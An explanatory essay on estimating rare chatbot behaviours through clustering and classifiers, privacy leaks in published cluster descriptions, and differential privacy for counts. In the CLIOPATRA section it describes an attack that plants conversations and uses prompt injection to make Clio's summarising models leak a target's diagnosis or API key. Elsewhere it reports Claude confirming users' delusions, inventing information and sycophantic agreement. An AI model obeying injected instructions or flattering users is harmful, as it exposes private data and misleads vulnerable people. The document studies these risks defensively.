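For a rare behaviour, dividing the size of a group by the size of the sample could greatly overestimate or underestimate its prevalence.

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 375 would involve suicidal intent if the rate were 0.15%. Their summaries may mostly concern debts, exams, illness or a break-up, and k-means would then spread them over groups that are mainly about those subjects and whose names would probably not mention suicide. Even if the algorithm separated all 375 from the other conversations, splitting them by subject into ten equal groups would leave about 37 in each, below a minimum group size of 50. A behaviour found in 0.01% of conversations would have only 25 cases, too few to meet that minimum even in a single group.

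According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), some groups that are too small to publish get merged with others, so a published group may combine quite different activities. Each conversation also counts towards only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026. If Marta's summary had mentioned only the email, her conversation would have counted only towards a group about workplace messages.

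Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The model may word a summary differently the second time, and k-means usually starts from randomly placed centres. One run might put 300 conversations under "Discuss suicidal thoughts", while the next divides most of them between "Cope with losing a job" and "Manage severe depression". A group that doubles in size from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has become more common.

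Small groups tend to disappear, and the names of the remaining groups tend to be exaggerated. Anthropic attributes the exaggeration partly to questions that force an answer. If a facet's question is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, even those in which it behaved well. Anthropic suspected that a badly phrased question had caused this kind of problem in the pilot, and withheld all the results for one facet.

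The prompts add to the problem by making names that clearly describe harmful behaviour "slightly preferred", because Anthropic also wants the system to catch misuse. Claude tends to report a problem when it is unsure, and the group's name can then exaggerate it. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy". The names also emphasise the most worrying conversations in a group, so a typical conversation is often milder than the name suggests.

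The 2024 accuracy figures came from facets about the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic says that nobody should cite them to support groups about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. To estimate prevalence, it recommends classifiers with fixed categories, and clustering to see what each category contains.

### Flag first, then cluster the flagged set

Anthropic had already used this combination for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. One classifier removed those that mainly produced content, such as cover letters and short stories. A second labelled the rest with whichever of six categories applied: counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play and sexual role-play. Role-play counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.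 This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total, which Anthropic classed as affective. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the total, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

Marta's conversation could count as both counselling and companionship when several labels were allowed. In every category except sexual role-play, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice.

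The researchers then ran Clio to find out what people were talking about. Topics in the companionship conversations included persistent loneliness and existential dread. In the counselling category, some people were working through anxiety or stress at work, while others were producing clinical documents and assessment materials. Anthropic presented the document writing as a finding about mental health professionals, but the classifier's instructions excluded tasks such as writing case summaries. At least some of these conversations therefore look like false positives, which no one could have detected from the 2.9% figure alone.

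Clustering also helped check for missed cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that Claude separately judged whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those that were, 86% also fell into one of the six categories. The researchers used Clio to examine the other 14% and often found medical questions, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, which they had meant to exclude. Because Claude made both judgments, the check could not reveal distress that Claude missed both times.

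Human raters also labelled 100 conversations that users had consented to share. Claude agreed with the raters on the affective category 84.3% of the time, but 100 conversations are far too few to estimate the false-flag rate precisely.

A later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, reported by the University of Michigan, found that about 6% of people's chats sought personal advice. More than a third of these chats concerned careers or personal finance, and many of those would probably not have counted as affective in 2025, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled.

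*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study how often a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a user's values or what happened afterwards.

A small, fast model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those from users with malicious intent. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four risk factors: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Where there was potential for harm, the larger model checked for signs that the harm had occurred.

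| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Severe potential to distort reality, such as Claude confirming a delusion or inventing information | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude wrote | 0.018% |

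In a sample of this size, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. Clustering the whole sample by topic would probably have scattered them among ordinary chats about neighbours, religion and physics. Sharma and colleagues instead had the model summarise the relevant behaviour in each flagged conversation and then clustered those summaries. For distorted reality, this sorted 7,200 moderate or severe cases into 132 groups of about 55 each. In one group, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it told users they really were prophets or divine beings.

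The groups again revealed conversations that the classifiers had flagged wrongly. The classifier for treating the chatbot as an authority had picked up conversations where the roles were reversed and users made Claude call *them* "Master". One of the groups for moderate vulnerability consisted of long role-plays about fictional characters with suicidal thoughts. Only two of these role-plays had users who briefly mentioned their own distress or said they were using the story to process trauma.

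The rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The initial screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a test, so it probably missed about a tenth. One person checked the severity ratings by making 350 judgments, about 50 for each of the seven scales, and over 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of the human's. A "severe" rating from Claude counts as a success even when the human chose "moderate", so the result is weak evidence that the rate of severe cases is accurate. The published range for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

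Their breakdowns of the flagged conversations are weaker still. For example, the researchers estimated how many of the 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability involved suicidal thoughts by having a model read the descriptions of the 562 groups, then weighting its answers by group size. If 15 people in a group of 55 had expressed such thoughts and the description mentioned them, all 55 could be counted. Asking the classifier about each conversation would avoid that error.

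## What published cluster summaries can reveal

A group's description can also reveal something about one of its members. Clio's redaction instructions, minimum group size and auditing model are meant to prevent this, but each can fail.

### How one person's details get through

The summarising model has to leave out names and places, but it can't leave out the subject of the conversation, which is often the private part. *CLIOPATRA*, a study by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, measured how often patient details remained when Claude Haiku 3 summarised 100 artificial medical chats under Clio's instructions. The patient's diagnosis remained in 49% of the summaries, gender in 53%, symptoms in 27% and age in 22%.

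AI models can sometimes work out who someone is from details like these. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, then asked AI models, most of them with web search, to name the person behind each one. It also masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had identified, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) similarly traced redacted records of people's AI use to specific individuals. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) linked particular scientific works to 6 of 24 redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

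Those studies used long transcripts or records, not short summaries or group descriptions, so their success rates don't carry over to Clio.

Grouping normally removes most of the remaining identifying detail. The model that names Marta's group of 121 conversations reads only 50 of the summaries, so hers has a 41% chance of being included, and the model is told to choose a name that fits most of the group. In a group of 50, it would read every summary. The auditing model then receives only the finished description, so it can't account for what Marta's sister or manager already knows about her.

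### Descriptions that quote their users

The simplest leak happens when a description copies text from a conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. About 60% contained a "canary", a planted string such as an invented email address or phone number. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples from it.

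Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had a description that leaked at least one, so a reader would find somebody's details in nearly every one of these descriptions. Most groups leaked just one string, so only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances leaked (2.8%), which puts the risk for a user at about one in 36.

Mehta then withheld groups with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to delete emails, phone numbers and similar strings from the remaining descriptions. Leaks fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The zero is weak evidence of protection, because the software was set to delete strings shaped like the canaries. The test also counted only exact copies, so a description like "a night nurse in Leeds whose husband died in March" would have passed. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, so it's unclear whether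 withholding the 22 groups added any protection.

Clio prompts its models to paraphrase, so the 96.2% result is weak evidence of how often Clio leaks by accident. The result is more relevant to a provider that wants to add "representative examples" to its reports.

### Planted conversations

A minimum group size hides a person only if the attacker does not control the other accounts in the group. In *CLIOPATRA*, the attacker knows a few facts about the target and uses several accounts to plant conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the target's conversation is grouped with these, the group can meet the minimum size with only one real person in it. The attacker also uses prompt injection, planting instructions in the text that push the models processing it to include the target's private details in the group's description.

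Privacy researchers have known for decades that attackers can defeat minimum group sizes like this, as the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines pointed out in *Research highlight*. The new part is prompt injection, which can make a description include details that only one member of the group mentioned and that it would usually leave out.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that they built with a minimum group size of 50, not Anthropic's system or any real user. They ran the copy on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one artificial medical chat, and repeated this for 100 targets. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and knew the minimum group size and which models the copy used.

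With Claude models running the copy, the attacker got the right diagnosis for 34% of targets using a simple text search of the descriptions, and for 39% using a language model to read them. When the descriptions gave no answer, the attacker guessed from the known facts, and guessing alone was right for 22% of targets. A stricter version of the text search, which returned a diagnosis only when the matching description contained one, was right for 17% of targets and returned nothing for the other 83%. About half of the 34% therefore came from lucky guesses.

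The cautious version of the attack is more worrying because the attacker knows which answers to trust. The planted conversations name no disease, so any disease in the description almost certainly came from the target. The study's headline figure, up to 65% of chats with nearly perfect precision, comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for, leaked less.

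The researchers also gave the attacker five symptoms and varied the number of chats that Clio analysed. These are the results with Claude models:

| Chats analysed | Targets for whom the cautious version answered, always correctly | Correct diagnoses when the attacker also guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 52% |

Guessing from the five symptoms without any descriptions was right about half the time, so at 100,000 chats the attack barely improved the attacker's overall score. In a bigger set, the target's conversation can fall into more groups and is less likely to join the planted ones. The 2% figure comes from two targets out of 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The runs in Anthropic's pilot were larger still, at about 250,000 conversations each.

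The artificial chats probably made the attack easier, because the researchers required each one to state the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, while many real users would mention only one or two of these. In a second experiment, the target had included an API key, a kind of password for software, in a request for help building an app. The attacker recovered the full 24-character key, which is too long to guess, from 56 of 100 such chats. However, the chats included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have helped keep it in the summary.

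### What the auditing model missed

*CLIOPATRA* tested the auditing step separately. Across four model families, with five known symptoms and 1,000 chats, the cautious attack found a diagnosis in 163 descriptions. The auditor failed none of them and gave 57.7% the top privacy score of 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all four families made no difference.

The auditor's reasons were that the descriptions had no names or locations, that age and gender were common information, and that the medical conditions were generic. That answer is defensible on Clio's scoring scale, since a 50-year-old man with pneumonia could be any of thousands of people. The problem is that the scale rates the text by itself, while the attacker already knows whom it describes. This also explains how the auditor could score 98% in Anthropic's own test, which used invented details such as names and addresses.

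Human reviewers might notice an odd description, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every group before releasing data from the pilot. The study did not test human review, but it found that a disguised version of the attack worked about as well as the original. In the disguised version, most descriptions from the Claude models no longer mentioned age or gender.

A diagnosis without a name can still be a privacy leak, although Clio's instructions mainly list things like names, locations and phone numbers. Anthropic's own privacy threat model, an August 2026 document that sets out which attacks the company's published data should withstand, lists inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a harm.

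### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) came with a public dataset of the group descriptions from the pilot. Before the release, the company gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly from an attacker's point of view. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users or otherwise violate the threat model.

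The threat model assumes a competent, motivated outsider who has capable AI models, public information about possible targets and everything Anthropic has published about the study. It counts four outcomes as harms: learning a sensitive fact about someone, linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, exposing a small group such as a local congregation, and revealing an organisation's private activities. An attacker can succeed without narrowing a group down to one person. Narrowing it down to twenty people matters little if all they share is a liking for swimming, but is much more serious if they want advice on leaving a partner.

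The lab could not identify any user, but it linked one group with high confidence to a popular open-source software project because the group's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. The company still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

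The lab's failed search is better evidence than *CLIOPATRA* of what someone can learn just by reading published descriptions, because the lab worked with real ones. It doesn't contradict the *CLIOPATRA* attack, because the lab could not plant conversations. It is reassuring that skilled people searched for two weeks and failed, but they had no list of true identities to check against, so their result can't be used to estimate the rate of exposure. Wen and Li had the same difficulty with Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews, where they verified 43 matches but could not tell how many they had missed.

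Larger minimums would also make it harder for an attacker to plant conversations. If Anthropic raised the minimum to 500 conversations and 500 accounts, and Clio still read only 50 summaries per group, an attacker would need hundreds of accounts, and the model would read the target's summary only one time in ten. However, larger minimums would hinder research into rare behaviours. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a sample of 250,000 would contain 375 cases, too few to publish even as a single group.

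### Recovering a withheld count

Published numbers can also reveal private information. Anthropic withholds any category with too few users, but a reader can sometimes work out the missing figure by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed "low" frustration and 29% showed "medium", so the one remaining conversation must have been "high". This works whenever the categories cover every conversation and only one is missing.

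Rounding makes subtraction much less precise in large groups. If the same rounded percentages described 10,000 conversations, the missing category could contain anywhere from 0 to about 200. In a group of 100, each conversation is exactly one percentage point, so rounding to whole percentages hides nothing. A provider can prevent the subtraction by also withholding a second category, but the summary then loses a figure that was harmless by itself.

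Anthropic considers a recovered count harmful only if it leads to one of the disclosures in its threat model. That seems reasonable when the categories record frustration. If they recorded suicidal intent, a reader would learn that one person in the group had expressed it, but usually not who. An attacker who had planted the other 99 conversations would have a much better idea who that person was.

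*CLIOPATRA* raises the possibility of a similar attack on OpenAI's system but does not test it. That system uses fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels prevent a model from writing out someone's medical history, but planted conversations could still help a real one reach the threshold.

### Whether planting is a realistic threat

Anthropic considers it possible to plant conversations, but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The company reveals the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers will ask. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in a random sample of a vast amount of traffic, end up in the same cluster, and get past automated and human review.

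Sampling is the strongest part of this argument, because the main experiments in *CLIOPATRA* included the target's conversation and all the planted ones in the analysis. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample. *CLIOPATRA* notes that an attacker can plant extra copies and answer only when the attack works, but planting more doesn't make the study more likely to pick the target's conversation. A target with one relevant conversation has a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. Someone like Marta, with perhaps 100 conversations about the same loss, has about a 10% chance of having at least one included. People who return to a chatbot night after night, the group that studies of emotional dependence focus on, are therefore more exposed than the average user.

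*CLIOPATRA* replies that wider access and publication give attackers a motive. When only employees could read the cluster descriptions, an outsider who planted conversations would have needed an employee to look up the result. Now anyone can download the pilot's descriptions, and Anthropic hopes to expand the programme. Before the pilot's data came out, Ted had argued that an internal tool with sampling and good access controls might not have needed stronger guarantees, but that Anthropic's 2024 privacy analysis did not rely on those conditions and presented Clio's design as safe in itself.

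The researchers also argue that privacy has to hold for outliers, so exposing two people in 100 is a serious breach. By that standard, Anthropic's argument about cost is not enough, because a high cost makes an attack unlikely but doesn't limit what a successful one reveals. A formal guarantee such as differential privacy would limit that. For most users, though, the practical risk from the descriptions published so far looks small.

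The risk is harder to judge in studies that first select sensitive conversations and then cluster only those. Sharma and colleagues clustered about 7,200 cases of distorted reality, which is within the range where planting worked for 8% to 26% of targets. But planted conversations would first have to trigger the right classifier. The target's conversation would then have to be clustered with them rather than with thousands of similar ones, whereas the medical chats in the experiment were mostly surrounded by unrelated WildChat conversations. Neither the attack experiments nor the Imperial College audit covered a study of this kind.

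## Differential privacy for counts of rare conversations

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a statistic that any published result would have been almost as likely if one person's data had been missing. This limits what an attacker can learn about that person, even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. A minimum group size does not provide this limit when an attacker controls the other accounts in a group.

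### What the definition requires

Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them also contains Marta's data. A randomised procedure M turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S] + δ

The condition must also hold with x and x′ swapped, and with anyone else in Marta's place. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of a 2006 paper, sets out the basic form, in which δ is zero.

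With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so adding or removing Marta's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. An attacker's odds can change by at most the same factor. Suppose her sister thinks there is a 10% chance that Marta is among the users flagged for suicidal intent. A count published with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 23%.

The δ term allows for rare failures of this limit. Dwork and colleagues explain the danger with a procedure that publishes each person's full record with a small probability. If that probability is one in a million and the dataset covers a million people, the procedure exposes one person on average each time it runs, yet it satisfies the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶. They therefore want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. With a million users and δ = 10⁻⁸, even a procedure of this kind would expose someone in only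 about one of every 100 runs.

### Adding noise to a count

One person can change a count of flagged users by at most one. The *Laplace mechanism* hides a change of that size by adding a random number Y:

published count = true count + Y, where Y has probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|)

The noise is most likely to be close to zero, is equally likely to be positive or negative, and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Suppose that Marta's data raise the true count from 1,499 to 1,500 and the provider publishes 1,502. The noise must then be 2 if her data were included and 3 if they were not. Noise of 2 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 3, which is the largest ratio that the definition permits.

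Dwork and colleagues define the "sensitivity" of a result as the most that one person can change it, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a classifier. The sensitivity of a count is 1 regardless of how many people are in the dataset, so the noise does not grow with the sample.

In a sample of 1,000,000 users with 1,500 cases, noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 users, and 95% of the time it moves the count by less than 3. Sampling error is much larger, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 39 users. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the noise raises the total standard deviation from 38.70 to 38.73. The published rate would be about 0.15% with or without the noise.

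| ε | Largest factor by which an attacker's odds can change | A suspicion of 10% can rise to | Standard deviation of the noise on a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 14 users |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 1.4 users |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.7 users |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.14 users |

For a single overall rate from a large sample, strong privacy barely reduces accuracy. Even at ε = 0.1, the added noise is much smaller than the sampling error.

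### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about a person as a consequence of including their data. It does not stop anyone from applying a general finding to that person. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk, whether or not she took part. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) do not consider such a study to have leaked the smoker's information, even if an insurer then charges the smoker more. A chatbot provider might similarly publish that recently widowed people who chat every night have a high rate of suicidal intent. Marta's sister, knowing that Marta fits this description, could then worry about her even if Marta was not in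 the sample.

The protection also weakens for groups, because the limit for k people together is k times ε. At ε = 1, adding or removing the data of ten members of a small congregation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Noise that hides one member's data may therefore not hide that most of the congregation is in crisis.

Adding noise also does not correct the classifier's errors. The better classifier in the earlier example flagged 2,199 users although there were only 1,500 true cases, and a differentially private count would be 2,199 give or take 1.4. The provider can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction after adding the noise without weakening the guarantee, because anything computed from a differentially private result is equally private. With that classifier, the correction increases the noise from 1.4 users to 1.8.

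Finally, the guarantee covers only what the provider releases. An employee who can see the exact count or open the chats learns as much as they would without differential privacy. Protecting users from the provider as well requires another method, such as adding noise to the data before collecting it.

### Small subgroups

If a subgroup of 2,000 users has 3 true cases, a noise standard deviation of 1.4 is nearly half the count. The noise alone can put the published count anywhere from about 0 to 6, which is a rate between 0% and 0.3%.

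The estimate would have been poor even without the noise, because the number of cases in such a small subgroup varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7. Adding the noise raises the standard deviation to 2.2. In general, the noise is larger than the sampling error of a rare behaviour when the expected number of cases is below 2/ε², which is 2 cases at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.1.

A provider can publish counts for all 500 such subgroups in the million without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as each user belongs to only one subgroup. Removing a person then changes only one count. Breaking the same users down a second time, for instance by age as well as by country, does weaken the guarantee, because each person now affects two counts.

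With so few cases, the noisy count will sometimes be negative. Replacing negative counts with zero does no harm to privacy, but it biases totals upward because it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. At ε = 1, a hundred subgroups with no cases would appear to have about 50 in total. A provider that wants readers to add up or average its subgroups should publish the negative numbers.

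### Repeated releases

The manager of the twelve-person firm got a strong hint about Dana by comparing two weekly counts. Dwork and Roth call this a differencing attack.

Each additional published statistic about the same people weakens the protection that noise provides. The simplest way to track this is to add up the values of ε. If a provider wants a yearly total of 1 and publishes 52 weekly counts, each count gets ε = 1/52. The standard deviation of the noise rises to √2 × 52, about 73.5 users, or 5% of a count of 1,500.

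That is nearly twice the sampling error of 39. If each week's sample is independent, the count would have to rise by about 230 users (15%) from one week to the next to be distinguishable from the noise and sampling error combined, compared with about 107 (7%) without the noise. The average over a year would still be accurate, because averaging reduces the noise to about 10 users. For the subgroup with 3 expected cases, weekly counts would be useless.

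The provider could use ε = 1 every week instead. The noise would go back to 1.4 users, but the limit for a user flagged every week would be 52 over the year. An attacker who knew the rest of the count could detect that user by averaging the weekly results, since the error in a 52-week average is only 0.2 users.

Repeated releases need less noise if the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. This requires δ to be above zero. The standard deviation of the noise then grows with the square root of the number of releases. For 52 weekly releases at a yearly ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, it is about 37 users a week, half that of the Laplace version.

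### One message or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ by one person's data, but a provider can also apply it to datasets that differ by one message, conversation or upload. The choice of this *privacy unit* can matter more than the value of ε.

Suppose a provider counts flagged messages and adds noise at ε = 1 to protect one message at a time. Removing a user with one flagged message changes the count by 1, which noise of 1.4 hides well. Removing a user with 200 changes it by 200, and an attacker who knows roughly what the rest of the count should be would notice. The formal limit for that user is ε = 200, which gives no meaningful protection, even though the provider can truthfully advertise ε = 1.

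The users with the least protection are therefore those who write about a sensitive subject most often. Making the user the unit avoids this.

Systems for analysing AI use differ in the unit of data they protect. *Urania* protects one conversation. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that Google's system for analysing data from people's devices protects one upload. They plan to let analysts choose other units, such as everything from one user in one week. A weekly unit is much better than a single message, but privacy loss can still add up over longer periods. At ε = 1 per user per week, the yearly limit for a person who is in crisis all year is ε = 52.

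### Limits on what each person contributes

Noise can hide a person's contribution to a count only if that contribution has a maximum. In a count of users, each person adds at most one. In a count of messages, the provider has to set a limit per user and ignore any messages above it.

Suppose that 1,400 users have one flagged message each and another 100 have 200 each, for a total of 21,400 flagged messages. With the user as the unit and ε = 1, the limit has these effects:

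| Most messages counted per user | Count before noise | Flagged messages left out | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 93% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 89% | 14 |
| 50 | 6,400 | 70% | 71 |
| 200 | 21,400 | none | 283 |

A low limit gives a precise estimate that is far too small, and collecting more data will not correct the error. For a sample of this size, the provider should choose a limit of 200, because noise of 283 is only 1.3% of the count. In a sample a hundredth of the size, with 214 flagged messages, the same noise would be larger than the count.

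The best limit depends on how the messages are spread over users, which the analyst may not know and is not supposed to look up. Google's system picks a limit automatically by estimating the 83rd percentile of people's contributions in a random part of the data, then applying it to the rest. This rule works well when most people contribute similar amounts, but it can fail badly when a few people contribute nearly everything. In the example above, 93% of flagged users have only one flagged message, so the 83rd percentile among them would be 1, and a limit of 1 would exclude 93% of the flagged messages from the count.

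Even the choice of limit can leak information. Cheu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Alice's data belong either to a group called "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 99 fake users, 82 in one group and 17 in two. Ranked by number of groups, Alice is 83rd of the 100 users, so the exact 83rd percentile would be 1 if she is only in "normal" and 2 if she is also in "embarrassing". Google's system therefore adds noise to the percentile too.

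Counts of users also need a limit if the provider publishes several of them. OpenAI's three mental health groups overlap, so one user can change all three counts. A provider could split ε between the three counts, which raises the noise on each from 1.4 to 4.2 users. Or it could count each user in only one group, but that would undercount the behaviours of users who show more than one.

### Categories fixed in advance and categories found in the data

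In all the examples so far, the provider wrote the list of categories before looking at the data. It can then publish a noisy count for every category, including the empty ones, and the list reveals nothing about the data. Some of the small counts will be pure noise. With 1,000 empty categories and ε = 1, about 25 would show a count of 3 or more.

Categories derived from the data are riskier because their names alone can reveal information. Suppose a language model makes up its own labels, and one is "asks the chatbot to speak as a dead husband who drove ambulances". If Marta is the only user with that label, its appearance in a table shows that her data were in the sample, because the label could not have appeared without them. Adding noise to the count does not hide this.

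The usual solution is to add noise to the count of each category found and publish only those whose noisy count reaches a threshold T. The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single user almost never gets through. The noisy count for such a category is 1 + Y, and the Laplace distribution gives

Pr[1 + Y ≥ T] = ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1))

This probability must be no more than δ. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

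T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, T is 1 + 17.7, or about 19 users. The formula assumes that each user can appear in only one category. If users can appear in up to five categories, the same reasoning with five times the noise gives a threshold of about 98 users.

In a sample of a million users, a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15% would have 1,500 cases and easily pass the threshold. A behaviour that affects one user in a million would have about one case, and its chance of appearing in the results would be one in 100 million. With four cases, the chance would still be only about one in 5 million. The provider would need a sample of around 19 million users for an even chance of seeing the behaviour.

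Listing the category in advance removes the threshold but doesn't help much in this case, because the provider would publish a count of about 1 with noise of 1.4, which readers couldn't distinguish from zero. A fixed list is more useful for behaviours with perhaps 5 to 20 cases, because it would give a rough count where a threshold would usually hide them.

The threshold also inflates the published counts of the smallest categories. A category with 15 users is published only about 1% of the time, when the noise is large and positive. Its published count is then 19.7 on average, almost a third too high.

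Google's system supports both kinds of category. OpenAI Signals uses fixed topic labels but merges rare work activities into an "other" code, and OpenAI leaves countries with insufficient data off its map. Any provider that makes such choices from exact counts needs to account for them separately, because whether a category appears then depends on the data, and adding noise to the published numbers does not protect that information.

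### The noise in OpenAI Signals

OpenAI does publish its parameters. The data dictionary for the first release of Signals gives ε = 2, with one message as the unit, and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in the sample sent in the period. Dwork and colleagues recommend a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A δ this large is less harmful here than in the procedure that publishes whole records, because OpenAI uses Gaussian noise and so never publishes anyone's message this way. With Gaussian noise, δ covers unusual results that reveal somewhat more than ε allows.

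Signals has 24 tables, such as messages by topic or by age group, and one message can count in up to 21 of them, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. For Gaussian noise, the combined effect of one message is at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. For Laplace noise, it would be the full sum, up to 31.5, so Gaussian noise is better suited to a release with many tables.

OpenAI then reduces the noise because the figures come from a random sample. An attacker who wants to learn about a particular message doesn't know whether the sample includes it, and at about one message in 800,000, it almost certainly doesn't. If s is the share of messages sampled, the noise only has to meet a weaker standard within the sample:

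ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s)

With ε = 2 and a sampling rate of one message in 800,000, ε′ is about 15. If N means all the messages from which the sample was drawn, OpenAI's formulas give noise with a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 messages per count. Most of the protection therefore comes from the sampling. If an attacker knew that a message was in the sample, the limit on privacy loss would be about 15 instead of 2.

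Noise of 2.4 messages barely affects the published figures. A topic with 10% of the messages accounts for 10,000 in a month's sample, with a sampling error of about 95. Rounding its share to three decimal places can shift the count by up to 50. The noise would make a count of the ten or so messages with signs of psychosis or mania moderately less precise, but sampling error and rounding would still matter more.

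The choice of unit is the weaker part of the guarantee. The staging copy of OpenAI's methodology page describes the noise as hiding the presence of "any single individual (or small group)", but the guarantee in the dictionary covers only a single message. In practice, a user with 200 messages in a month is fairly safe, because the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1 in 4,000. But OpenAI could not easily turn this into a formal guarantee for users. Its software detaches messages from accounts before labelling them, so OpenAI would have to limit each user's contribution while drawing the sample.

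Using messages as the unit also makes it easier to publish monthly counts. Each message belongs to only one month, so adding a new month doesn't weaken the protection for earlier messages. A guarantee for users would have to cover people who return in many months, so the noise would have to grow as it did in the weekly example.

These parameters belong to the first release and may have changed since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) added country-by-country figures in August, and by October OpenAI had reached version 3.0. Going from 21 to 26 tables per message would increase Gaussian noise by only about 11%. Publishing old months again could weaken privacy more. If OpenAI added fresh noise to the same messages in three versions, each at ε = 2, the simple rule of adding the ε values would give a total of 6. If it left the old figures unchanged, the total would still be 2.

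### Why an undisclosed ε is a problem

A provider that says only that it "uses differential privacy" could be using the ε from any row of the table above. At ε = 0.1, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 11%, and at ε = 10 it can become near certainty. A provider could truthfully make the same claim at either value, because the definition sets no maximum for ε, and Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of ε as a matter of policy.

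Outsiders usually can't work out the amount of noise from the published figures. In Signals, the smallest step between two rounded shares corresponds to 100 messages, which hides noise of 2.4. Without knowing the amount of noise, readers can't calculate error bars. If a subgroup's count goes from 3 to 6, they can't tell whether more people are in crisis or the software drew a different random number. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) wrote documentation to help with this problem for two Wikipedia pageview datasets, one protected by rounding and the other by differential privacy.

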